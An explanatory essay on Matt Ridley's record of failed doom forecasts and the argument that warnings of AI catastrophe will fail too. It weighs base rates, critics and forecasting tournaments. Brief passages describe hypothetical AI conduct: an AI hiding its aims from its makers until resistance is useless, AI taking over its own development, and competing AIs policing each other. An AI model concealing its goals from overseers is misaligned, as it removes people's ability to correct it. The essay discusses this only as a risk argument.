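# Matt Ridley's "Apocalypse Not" and the argument that AI doom forecasts will fail too

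## Which failed forecasts did Ridley list, and how has the list held up?

Matt Ridley, a British science writer, has argued since 2010 that public predictions of catastrophe have a very poor record. *The Rational Optimist* (2010; Lithuanian edition *Racionalusis optimistas*, 2013) has a long chapter on pessimism since 1900, which he condensed into a list for a 2012 Wired cover story, "Apocalypse Not". A longer version of the essay, with passages that Wired cut for space, is on his website as Ridley (2012), *A history of failed predictions of doom*. Other writers have since used the same kind of record to argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe will probably fail, because most forecasts of catastrophe have. Their argument depends on the record being accurate.

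A doom forecast is a public prediction of very large harm to a society, to civilisation or to humanity. A base rate is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. If 5 of 100 comparable doom forecasts came true, the base rate is 5 per cent. The reference class is the set of past cases that someone chooses as comparable, and the base rate depends heavily on that choice. Virologists' warnings about new viruses may have a very different base rate from preachers' dates for the end of the world. Ridley's reference class is very wide. He opens the essay with the Mayan calendar, the Millerites of 1843 and the radio preacher Harold Camping, and within a few paragraphs moves on to economists, ecologists and President Carter. He lists failures but doesn't work out a base rate, which would also require the total number of comparable forecasts.

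### The four groups

Ridley sorts his examples under four headings, modelled on the four horsemen of the Apocalypse. The table lists the most specific forecasts under each heading and the outcomes he reports in the essay or the book.

| Group | Who and when | Forecast | Outcome, according to Ridley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Paul Ehrlich, ecologist, around 1970 | A cancer epidemic cuts US life expectancy to 42 by 1980 | Life expectancy rose; cancer rates, lung cancer aside, fell 16% from 1950 to 1997 |
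| Chemicals | Life magazine, 1970 | City dwellers need gas masks within a decade; air pollution halves sunlight by 1985 | City air in rich countries improved greatly |
| Disease | Oprah Winfrey, citing "research studies", 1987 | One in five heterosexuals could be dead of AIDS by 1990 | No broad epidemic outside Africa |
| Disease | A study of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease | Up to 136,000 deaths | 176 deaths in the UK by 2012 |
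| Disease | World Health Organization (WHO), 2005 | 2 million to 7.4 million deaths from bird flu | About 200 deaths by late 2007 |
| People | William and Paul Paddock, *Famine 1975!*, 1967 | Mass famine by 1975; India, Egypt and Haiti beyond saving | No world famine |
| People | Ehrlich, *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Death rate fell, famine became rarer, food output per person rose |
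| Resources | Harrison Brown, US National Academy of Sciences, 1970 | Lead, zinc, tin, gold and silver all gone by 1990 | None ran out |
| Resources | Jimmy Carter, 1977 | World oil output stops rising sometime in the 1980s | Output kept rising |
| Resources | Dillon Ripley, Smithsonian Institution | 75 to 80% of species extinct by 1995 | Recorded losses of 1.3% of mammals and 1.4% of birds in four centuries |

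Several of these forecasts are as bad as Ridley suggests. Ehrlich wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked on now", so he can't argue that such programs prevented them. That same year, India issued a postage stamp to celebrate its wheat revolution. Brown gave a date by which five metals would run out, but mines still produce all five.

Other forecasts look different in the original sources. The figure of 136,000 is the top of a range that starts at 63, from a 2000 paper in Nature by Azra Ghani and colleagues. The outcome falls inside that range. The WHO's bird flu figure was an estimate of deaths in the next influenza pandemic, if one came. The H5N1 bird flu virus never spread easily between people and didn't cause a pandemic, so the 200 deaths don't test the estimate. (In the book Ridley uses a United Nations figure of 150 million, which was also the top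 of a range, starting at 5 million.) Newspapers frightened people with the high numbers, so Ridley's complaint is fair when applied to the public conversation but weaker when applied to the epidemiologists.

Ridley's list is also selective. Among the failures, he quotes the geophysicist M. King Hubbert, who forecast in 1956 that US natural gas production would peak at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year around 1970. Production went well past that. Ridley does not mention that Hubbert also forecast, in the same paper, that US oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970. Oil production did peak in 1970, and shale drilling took it past that record only in the late 2010s.

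AIDS is the strangest entry, because Ridley grants that the alarm was right and that the feared broad epidemic did arrive in Africa. He faults the US National Intelligence Council for predicting in 2000 that the disease would keep worsening in poor countries for at least ten years, when new infections had already peaked. But he reports in his own book that deaths did not start falling until 2005, so the council was wrong about infections and right about deaths for half the period. AIDS and mad cow disease were real hazards whose size some people overstated, whereas a false alarm is a warning about a hazard that turns out not to exist. The 1976 swine flu scare comes close to a false alarm. A single recruit died at Fort Dix, the Ford administration vaccinated more than 40 million people, and no epidemic followed.

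### Why Ridley thinks such forecasts fail

Ridley's main explanation for the failures is that forecasters extend a present trend and assume nothing else will change. He accepts that transport would stop if all of it needed oil and the oil ran out, but he rejects the premise. "The world will not continue as it is," he writes, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan excerpted for Econlib.

When demand for a mineral outgrows supply, its price usually goes up. Buyers then use less, and the higher price gives mining companies a reason to dig poorer ore or look for new deposits, and inventors a reason to look for a substitute. Ridley's examples are horizontal drilling, which opened up shale oil and gas, and glass fibre, which replaced copper cable. "Known reserves" are therefore a poor measure of what is left, because they include only what somebody has already had a reason to find. Ridley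 cites the economist Paul Romer's remark that every generation has seen the limits to growth and underestimated how many ideas remained undiscovered.

Ridley also observes that people have exhausted, or nearly exhausted, renewable resources such as mammoths, whales, passenger pigeons and the cedars of Lebanon, but no non-renewable ones. This is a bigger problem for his argument than he seems to realize. A likely reason for the pattern is that anyone could take a whale or a pigeon without paying for the loss, so hunters did not bear the cost of scarcity. If so, Ridley's mechanism works where somebody owns the thing at risk and has time to react, and his list is less reassuring about hazards where nobody does.

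Prices don't restrain viruses, so Ridley uses a separate argument for disease, which he takes from the evolutionary biologist Paul Ewald. A virus that spreads by casual contact does best when its host feels well enough to go to work and infect others, so natural selection should make such viruses milder over time. On this account, the 1918 influenza was so deadly because crowding in the trenches of the First World War let the virus spread even from dying men. Malaria and cholera can stay severe because mosquitoes and dirty water carry them from bedridden patients, but those diseases become less common as countries get richer.

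Ridley gives two reasons why people keep making and believing doom forecasts. One is incentives: no charity raises money by announcing that things are improving, and no reporter gets the front page with a disaster that has become less likely. The other is that people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. His best example is Lester Brown, an environmental writer who announced in 1974, 1981, 1984, 1989 and 1994 that food production was falling behind population, and repeated the claim when wheat prices doubled in 2007. Ridley also thinks false warnings can do harm. In the book he argues that the eugenics movement, which justified forced sterilisation by the threat of biological decline, did more harm than the supposed danger ever could have. Ridley (2013) wrote in *Superstition* that he worries most about "the people who make others worry about the wrong things".

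### What he concedes

Ridley's conclusion is milder than his title. Of the environmental forecasts of the past half century he writes, "Some came partly true; some were averted by action; some were wholly chimerical." He thinks people too often ignored the middle outcomes and treated the choice as one between catastrophe and hoax. In the book he goes further, naming Hitler, Mao, al-Qaeda and risky mortgage lending as cases where too few people listened to the pessimists. He knew the last case firsthand, having chaired Northern Rock, the British bank that suffered a run on its deposits in 2007. He also accepts in the book that banning the chemicals blamed for ozone loss was probably wise, though he is grudging about it in the essay.

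The essay's main target is climate change. Ridley asks why anyone should accept cataclysmic claims about warming from people with this track record, and he argues for a "lukewarm" position of 1 to 2 degrees Celsius of warming this century. He does not mention AI in the essay. In the last chapter of the book, he allows that by 2100 machines may be clever enough to design themselves, and that the world economy may then double in months or even weeks. He treats this as a possible source of growth and does not mention any danger.

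### Three entries that later evidence bears on

The entry that has held up worst is Ridley's own forecast about pandemics. In 2012 he wrote, "The truth is, a new global pandemic is growing less likely, not more." COVID-19 appeared a little over seven years later. Countries have reported about 7 million confirmed deaths to the WHO. Because that count misses people who died untested, the WHO also estimated excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) at 14.9 million for 2020 and 2021 alone.

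One pandemic cannot refute Ridley's claim about a trend in probabilities, because unlikely things happen, but we can check his reasons separately. He thought that casual-contact infections could thrive only by being mild. The COVID-19 virus spreads from people who have no symptoms yet, and those it kills usually die weeks after infection, when they have already passed it on. Their deaths barely reduce its spread, so the selection for mildness that Ridley relied on is weak. He had also played down Ebola as a disease of small, easily contained outbreaks, but it killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. His other reason held up very well. He wrote that even if a lethal virus went global, medicine was getting faster at sequencing it and devising a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the COVID-19 virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators had authorised the first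 vaccines by December.

In Ridley's table, the WHO's old forecast of 2 million to 7.4 million deaths from H5N1 is a ludicrous miss. As a rough guide to the next respiratory pandemic, the same range was about right for confirmed COVID-19 deaths and too low for excess deaths. The WHO can't claim to have predicted COVID-19, which was caused by a virus from a different family. Still, whether the warning counts as a failure depends on how narrowly one describes it, and the same will be true of many entries in any such list.

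Ridley wrote that by 2011 researchers had laid the supposed decline in sperm counts "to rest as a myth", and that few of them still believed there was much of an issue. He relied on a 15-year study of Danish recruits that found no change. That study, which ended around 2011, was too short and too recent to provide much evidence about the decline that Danish researchers had reported in 1992 for the previous fifty years. In 2017, Hagai Levine, Shanna Swan and colleagues pooled 185 studies and estimated that sperm concentration had fallen by about half between 1973 and 2011 among men in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. In 2022 they added data from other continents and found a similar decline there.

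Critics have raised fairly strong objections to the evidence that sperm counts are falling. Laboratories counted sperm differently in the 1970s, and the men who give samples are rarely typical. Marion Boulicault and colleagues argued in 2021 that average counts remain in the normal range and that above a certain level more sperm does not mean more fertility. In 2025 a group at the Cleveland Clinic pooled studies of American men and found no meaningful decline. Even a real decline would not show that plastics and pesticides caused it, as was originally claimed. So Ridley was wrong to call the matter closed, but the forecasters who spoke of fates worse than extinction have not been proved right either.

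The Ehrlich–Simon bet is the best-known example in this literature. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper, and let Ehrlich choose which ones. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. The loser would pay the difference between the basket's 1990 price, adjusted for inflation, and the original $1,000. The basket lost more than half its real value, and Ehrlich sent a cheque for $576.07.

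Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran Simon's bet with Ehrlich in 2010 over ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy replied in 2020 by measuring the metals' prices in the hours a person must work to buy them, and found that Simon would have won about seven times in ten. Both results can be true, because a metal whose real price rises by 10 per cent while wages rise by 30 per cent becomes more expensive compared with other goods but cheaper for a worker. Simon's win in the 1980s was therefore partly luck in the choice of dates, and it is weaker evidence than people take it to be. Ridley mocks a stronger forecast, though. Brown predicted that the metals would be gone by 1990, which didn't come close to happening by either measure.

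### The critics of 2012

The most direct attack at the time came from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate scepticism. Its *Matt Ridley* (2012) argues that many of the harms failed to arrive because governments acted: they phased out DDT, restricted ozone-destroying chemicals and passed clean air laws. These would be prevented disasters, meaning predicted harms that did not occur because people acted on the warning. Ridley counts such cases as failures for the forecaster, when they are successes. The piece compares him to a patient whose doctor cures him of a dangerous infection and later diagnoses cancer. The patient decides that the cancer can't be serious because the infection did not kill him. Ridley himself had supplied evidence for the objection when he wrote that the improvement in city air was "driven partly by regulation and partly by innovation".

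This objection works well for the chemicals group but poorly for much of the rest. Government action did not keep the world from running out of tin. On population, Ridley argues in Resource's *Ridley the world is getting greener* that growth slowed largely despite coercive policies, because fewer infants died and parents then planned smaller families. Food is a more mixed case, since public money paid for much of the plant breeding that raised harvests. But Ridley could point to the wording of the forecasts. Ehrlich said that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the death rate. Denis Hayes, who organised the first Earth Day in 1970, said it was already too late to avoid mass starvation. If action did avert those famines, the forecasters were wrong to insist that it couldn't. The objection does work for forecasters who said "unless we act", but identifying them requires checking each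 entry.

The environmental magazine Grist granted that Ridley makes his point well in most of his examples, but objected that he measures every threat against the apocalypse. The 1918 influenza killed about 3 per cent of the world's population and would still count as a non-apocalypse on that scale, so his thesis is safe before he examines any case. COVID-19 would also leave his record intact, which is a reason to distrust the standard.

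Ridley could reply that the forecasters failed by their own standards, since Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of deaths and Brown gave 1990 as his date. That reply works for specific forecasts like these, but not for the vaguer ones on his list. Ridley also counts among the failed cataclysms the economist Robert Heilbroner's 1974 remark that the outlook for man was "painful, difficult, perhaps desperate", which no event could clearly confirm or refute.

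## How is this record used against warnings about AI?

Writers who think that people worry too much about AI often point to lists like Ridley's. Their reasoning, the base-rate argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most past doom forecasts failed.
2. Warnings of AI catastrophe are doom forecasts of the same general kind.
3. Nobody has given a good enough reason to treat AI as an exception.
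4. So warnings of AI catastrophe are probably wrong.

This is a sensible way to reason about a case one knows little about. An insurer who knows only a driver's age charges the average for that age. People often leave the third premise unstated, but the argument needs it, because an insurer who learns that the driver is nearly blind stops using the average. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. If 5 per cent of comparable forecasts came true, a warning that AI will kill everyone would start with a 5 per cent chance of being right, which is high for an outcome that bad. Dismissing such warnings altogether would require a base rate very close to zero.

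### Who makes the argument

Ronald Bailey's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023) used the argument against an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, lists four failed forecasts: Bertrand Russell's 1963 odds of three to one against human survival, Ehrlich's prediction of famines, Ripley's prediction of a mass extinction of animals, and the geologist Colin Campbell's 2002 prediction that oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences that might include human extinction. Ridley also lists Ehrlich and Ripley. Bailey concludes only that people should take AI fears "with a grain of salt", and four hand-picked cases can't support much more than that.

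The letter is an odd target, though, because its signatories wrote that advanced AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and a statement about risk can't be proved wrong by a date passing, as Ehrlich's forecast was. A forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a better match. He wrote in Time that year that the most likely result of building superhuman AI is that everyone on Earth dies. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old scares over new technology, placed his warning next to Ehrlich's "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". Yudkowsky's forecast is as stark as Ehrlich's, but it has no date and depends on somebody building superhuman AI.

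James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a stronger claim than Bailey. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says the earlier ones all proved wrong. One of his examples is a pundit's warning, made the year before COVID-19 spread, that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis counts this as a failure because COVID-19 killed 7 million people over three years. But that figure covers only confirmed deaths, and the WHO's estimate of excess deaths is about twice as large for the first two years alone. The warning is therefore a poor example of a failed panic, since it was right about the hazard and at worst somewhat too high on the death toll.

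Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he regards as the one real existential threat that technology has produced. He bases this on how the weapons work, citing thousands of warheads on missiles that arrive in under 40 minutes. That is the right way to judge nuclear war. But if the details of a technology can take it out of the reference class, people who worry about AI can ask for AI to be judged on its details too, and Lewis offers no technical argument about AI.

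Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, bases his case partly on "the zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions", which he cites in his 2017 Scientific American column *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. If he means predictions of human extinction, the figure is correct, but it could not have been anything else, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true. Shermer also argues that AI had developed much more slowly than predicted, which left plenty of time to build in safeguards. AI's progress fit that description fairly well for its first sixty years but has fit it poorly since.

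Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) is more careful. He grants that people should evaluate each forecast's reasoning apart from the trend, and he looks for what the popular ones have in common. On his account, thinkers first describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then claim, on much weaker grounds, that it could happen within a decade or two. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years. He traces this pattern from interwar fears of air war through fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming to AI.

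Landau-Taylor's first case supports his argument less than he thinks. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. That civilisation survived the war, but bombers burned Dresden and Tokyo, and by Landau-Taylor's own figure about 7 per cent of Europeans died. Grist complained that Ridley measures every threat against the apocalypse, and that complaint also applies here.

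Landau-Taylor accepts that superhuman AI might be dangerous in principle, but he thinks the case for its arriving soon comes down to experts who "just kind of feel a vibe". Some of those experts have published detailed forecasts that can be checked. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of its pace, an estimate they revised to about 75 per cent in July. The forecast was still much better than a vibe, although it was too fast and they were marking their own work.

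### Trial and error

The argument is stronger when it explains why past forecasts failed instead of only counting the failures. The proposed explanation is that people notice when a technology starts to do harm and correct it, and forecasters leave this correction out. Ridley's account of how high prices cure shortages is one example. If the same process will work on AI, the record is evidence about AI even though AI is new.

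Bailey makes this case too. The signatories of the pause letter wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. He objects that this demands nearly perfect foresight, which nobody has. Engineers learn how a technology fails by using it, so on this view a long pause would mostly postpone that learning. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who asks why anyone should design controls before knowing how future AIs will fail, and he approves of OpenAI's policy of releasing weaker systems first. The argument has a lot of merit. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied crashes, and nobody could have written today's aviation rules in 1903.

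But trial and error works only if people can see the early failures and survive them. After a plane crash, engineers can study the wreckage and fix the next plane. Yudkowsky and others think that an AI much more capable than its makers could hide its aims until resistance was useless, so that people could not recover from the first serious failure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom Bailey cites in support, wrote that the company releases weaker systems to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, which makes sense only if such scenarios are possible. Hanson rejects them as "crazy", but Bailey's only argument for doing so is the record of earlier forecasts, and people had years to react to most of the hazards in that record.

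Humanity has survived every AI failure so far, and developers have corrected many of them. Bailey would expect this record, but so would Yudkowsky while AI systems are too weak to do more harm, so it does little to show which of them is right.

### Ridley's own view of AI

Ridley is also optimistic about AI, but for different reasons. In *Among The Machines, Not Within The Machines*, Ridley (2015) argued that human intelligence became powerful when trade and specialisation connected many brains, and that machine intelligence would likewise matter most in networks. In a Times column, *No need to fear the rise of the machines*, Ridley (2018) predicted that AI would keep augmenting people rather than replace them, as the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider had forecast for computers in 1960. He sounded a little less comfortable in a Hoover Institution interview, *Lord Matt Ridley Gives Us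 Reasons to Be Cheerful* (2024), where he admitted to being "spooked" by the thought that AI tools will learn from one another's falsehoods, though bad policy worries him more.

Ridley addressed AI catastrophe directly at a London conference in 2026. According to an account of the talk in the Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley*, he told the audience that people use the wrong pronoun for AI: "It's not it. It's them." He expects an ecosystem of many AI species that hold each other back. He compares them to viruses and great white sharks, which would kill us if they could but don't take over because they have to compete with everything else. Stephen McBride, in *New Podcast*, gives Ridley's practical conclusion as "Use an AI to catch an AI."

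None of these arguments draws on the list of failed forecasts, and Ridley doesn't seem to apply the list to AI in any well-known passage. He comes closest in the 2018 column, where he writes that AI is in a "hype cycle" and that Licklider will be right this time too, but there he is arguing from one old forecast that succeeded. Bailey, Lewis and the others make the base-rate argument about AI, and Ridley shouldn't be blamed for its faults.

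The main objection to Ridley's competition argument is that rivals can check one another without protecting bystanders. Human hunters competed, and no tribe ever ruled all the others, but they still helped wipe out the mammoths, which Ridley lists among the resources that people exhausted. Competition gave each hunter a reason to kill a mammoth before someone else did. People would be safe among competing AIs only if some of those AIs defended them and kept winning.

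### Does AI belong with the failed forecasts?

At a conference in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said she wasn't worried about AI because everything from trains to electricity was once "considered the end of the world". But nobody of standing seems to have predicted that either technology would end humanity. Some Victorian doctors feared that the jolting of railway carriages drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers in 1889 had good reason to fear overhead wires after one killed a lineman in full view of the street. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly said it was safe. Even the Y2K bug, which programmers spent years repairing, was a threat to computer systems rather than to human survival.

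With AI, many experts share the fear. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited researchers, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too.

That answers the train example but not the examples on Ridley's list. Ehrlich was a respected biologist, and Harrison Brown, who thought that five metals would run out by 1990, was a geochemist, so expert alarm alone can't make AI an exception. Experts much more rarely warn that the thing they are building could kill everyone. The nearest precedent is nuclear weapons, which Lewis exempts.

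Other critics look only at AI and accuse its safety advocates of having already raised false alarms. Around the end of 2024, a writer who shares the advocates' worries asked on Twitter for specific AI doom forecasts that had already failed, and received none. Some people offered proposals to regulate fairly weak models, which are not forecasts. Others cited OpenAI's 2019 delay in releasing GPT-2, an early language model, but that was over concerns about misinformation and similar misuse. The closest example was an unconfirmed report that the protest group StopAI had once claimed that models no bigger than some already in use risked causing extinction.

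This is weak evidence that the advocates have a clean record. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were sympathetic followers. Ben Garfinkel had pointed out in 2022 that Yudkowsky, at about 20, expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and human extinction as the default result. That forecast failed, although it concerned a different technology. Yudkowsky now refuses to give dates, so no missed deadline can prove him wrong. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proven wrong by a missed deadline until 2043. The writer who ran the search accepted a deadline: if no AI capable of overpowering humanity has appeared within about ten years, it will be fair to say that the advocates cried wolf.

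People who fear AI can also pick a reference class that suits them. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 post by Scott Alexander, gives an example. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0 per cent. But on about a dozen occasions a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and the older species disappeared each time, which gives a base rate of about 100 per cent. Alexander relies on neither figure, and his own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33 per cent. He thinks anyone who uses a base rate must first argue for the reference class behind it.

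The second class is no more reliable than the first. Some of the older species may have evolved into the newer ones, and most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA, so not every species that disappeared was exterminated. *Homo erectus* also didn't design its successors or have any chance to test them first. But the comparison does capture the worry that AI may become more intelligent than we are. Trains and tin shortages raised no such possibility, so a defender of the base-rate argument has to explain why that difference doesn't matter.

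### Forecasters who lean on base rates

Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record on questions that resolve within a year or two, and they tend to start from base rates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent and the median expert at 6 per cent. They differed most on AI, with superforecasters giving extinction from AI a 0.38 per cent chance and AI experts 3 per cent.

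Neither number should be taken as exact. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously. When the institute surveyed the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a 2023 follow-up by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. At the end, the sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the worried group put it at 20 per cent. Neither side had moved much. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents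 after humans arrived. This disagreement about reference classes explains at least part of the more than hundredfold difference between their forecasts.

Even the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40 per cent in the worried group. They differed mainly in expecting everything to take longer. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

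Superforecasters have done badly at predicting the speed of AI progress. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that occurred on four AI benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6 per cent. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar result from a contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, and they kept doing so in the second year, after machine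 learning researchers had adjusted.

Relying on base rates and assuming that nothing dramatic will happen works well in most fields, but it has worked poorly for AI benchmarks. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Both groups also expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

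Forecasts have continued to miss. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

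Forecasters can underestimate AI progress without underestimating the risk of catastrophe. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026, where the technical forecasts held up but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on how capable the systems are, how they behave and how people respond. Fast progress does weaken the sceptics' arguments that relied on having centuries to adapt. But the tournament gives no reason to think that better forecasters see more danger, or less, because accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely participants thought extinction was.

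## How often have warnings of disaster come true?

A list of failed forecasts can't show how often warnings of disaster come true, because its entries were chosen for having failed. Suppose experts and activists have issued 200 such warnings. If 90 per cent were false, there are 180 failures to choose from, and if only 40 per cent were false, there are still 80. A writer who wants 20 failures for an essay can easily find them in either case, so the list doesn't help readers tell which rate is right.

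The chance that 20 warnings drawn at random from the 200 would all be false is about 11 per cent if 90 per cent of the 200 are false, and less than one in 100 million if 40 per cent are. Ridley's list would be powerful evidence if he had drawn it at random, but he went looking for failures.

Single examples are even weaker evidence. One popular thread on social media recounted old fears about coffee and suggested that fears about AI are just as silly. A blogger who worries about AI named this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and tried to find a sensible reading of it. The example may be meant to remind people of many other needless scares, but that is useful only if such scares outnumber the dangers people worried about too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Nobody who brings up coffee has shown that they do. Coffee is also a poor example of a needless scare, because one of the old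 fears was that coffee houses would breed revolution, and French revolutionaries did organise in them.

The blogger admitted that his own side also argues this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that makes it possible. The blogger had liked this story, but it shows only that one confident denial was wrong. Other confident denials are correct, such as experts' statements that perpetual motion is impossible.

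Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, each gave several examples of past fears about technology in 2023. Andreessen compared fear of AI to the myth of Prometheus, who gave people fire. LeCun said in a debate that Socrates had feared writing, that the Catholic Church had feared the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. A critic on an online forum replied that both men had named only technologies that turned out safe enough to keep. The critic called this survivorship bias, the error of treating cases that passed a filter as typical of all cases. People who thought airships too dangerous for mass transport were right, so airships don't appear on such lists.

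One reader defended Andreessen and LeCun by noting that these technologies did not start out safe. Fire escaped from engines many times before engineers learned to contain it, and even fighter jets carry the extra weight of fire suppression systems. This argument is better than the list, but it is Bailey's point about trial and error and has the same limits. It also implies that the people who called fire dangerous were right.

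### Counting the warnings

A fair count needs a set of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. The sociologist Allan Mazur came close in *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless on American public controversies of 1948 to 1971 over the health risks of technology. Lawless chose the cases because they had become controversies, and by the time Mazur assessed them, scientists had had another generation to settle who was right. Resources' review of Mazur's book reports that he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken.

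Mazur also found that true and false warnings usually looked different from the start. A warning was more likely to be true if it came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if it came from a government official or a citizens' group. It was also more likely to be true if it appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference, which counts against treating lurid coverage as a sign that a danger is imaginary.

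These tendencies have important exceptions. Rachel Carson, whose 1962 book *Silent Spring* attacked the pesticide DDT, wrote as a private citizen, not for a research institution. Her readers also remembered two recent scares, a mistaken one about weedkiller on cranberries and a justified one about the drug thalidomide. Her warning looked doubtful by both of Mazur's signs, but DDT did seriously harm birds.

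The 58 per cent success rate is much higher than Ridley's readers would expect, but the warnings were about the health risks of particular products and chemicals, and few were doom forecasts. Lawless's method also left out warnings that never became controversial, which may have had a better or worse record.

### The critics' false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which someone had claimed that regulators acted on a false alarm. They found 88, most of them in a few books by critics of regulation. After checking each case against scientific reviews, they accepted only four as false alarms.

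Their definition explains much of this result. A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" if regulators suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence meant a probability of at least 67 per cent. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, list the verdicts on all 88:

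| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone loss, radon in houses |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified crops |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
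| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

The MMR scare was baseless and frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children, but it isn't among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. The four are only the confirmed cases of needless regulation, so the number of false alarms among the 88 is certainly higher. The 11 alarms without regulation aren't all false, though, since they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

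The two sides of the acid rain dispute drew different conclusions from the same research programme. Sceptics such as the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky held that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, lakes or health. Ridley calls it "a minor environmental nuisance somewhat abated". He quotes the 1990 findings of a ten-year, $500 million American research programme, which found no general or unusual decline of forests due to acid rain. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1996 report from the same programme, which also found that most forests were not known to be suffering. But it found damage to sensitive spruce and fir forests high in the mountains of the eastern United States, which might spread if the pollution continued. They therefore classed acid rain as a real risk.

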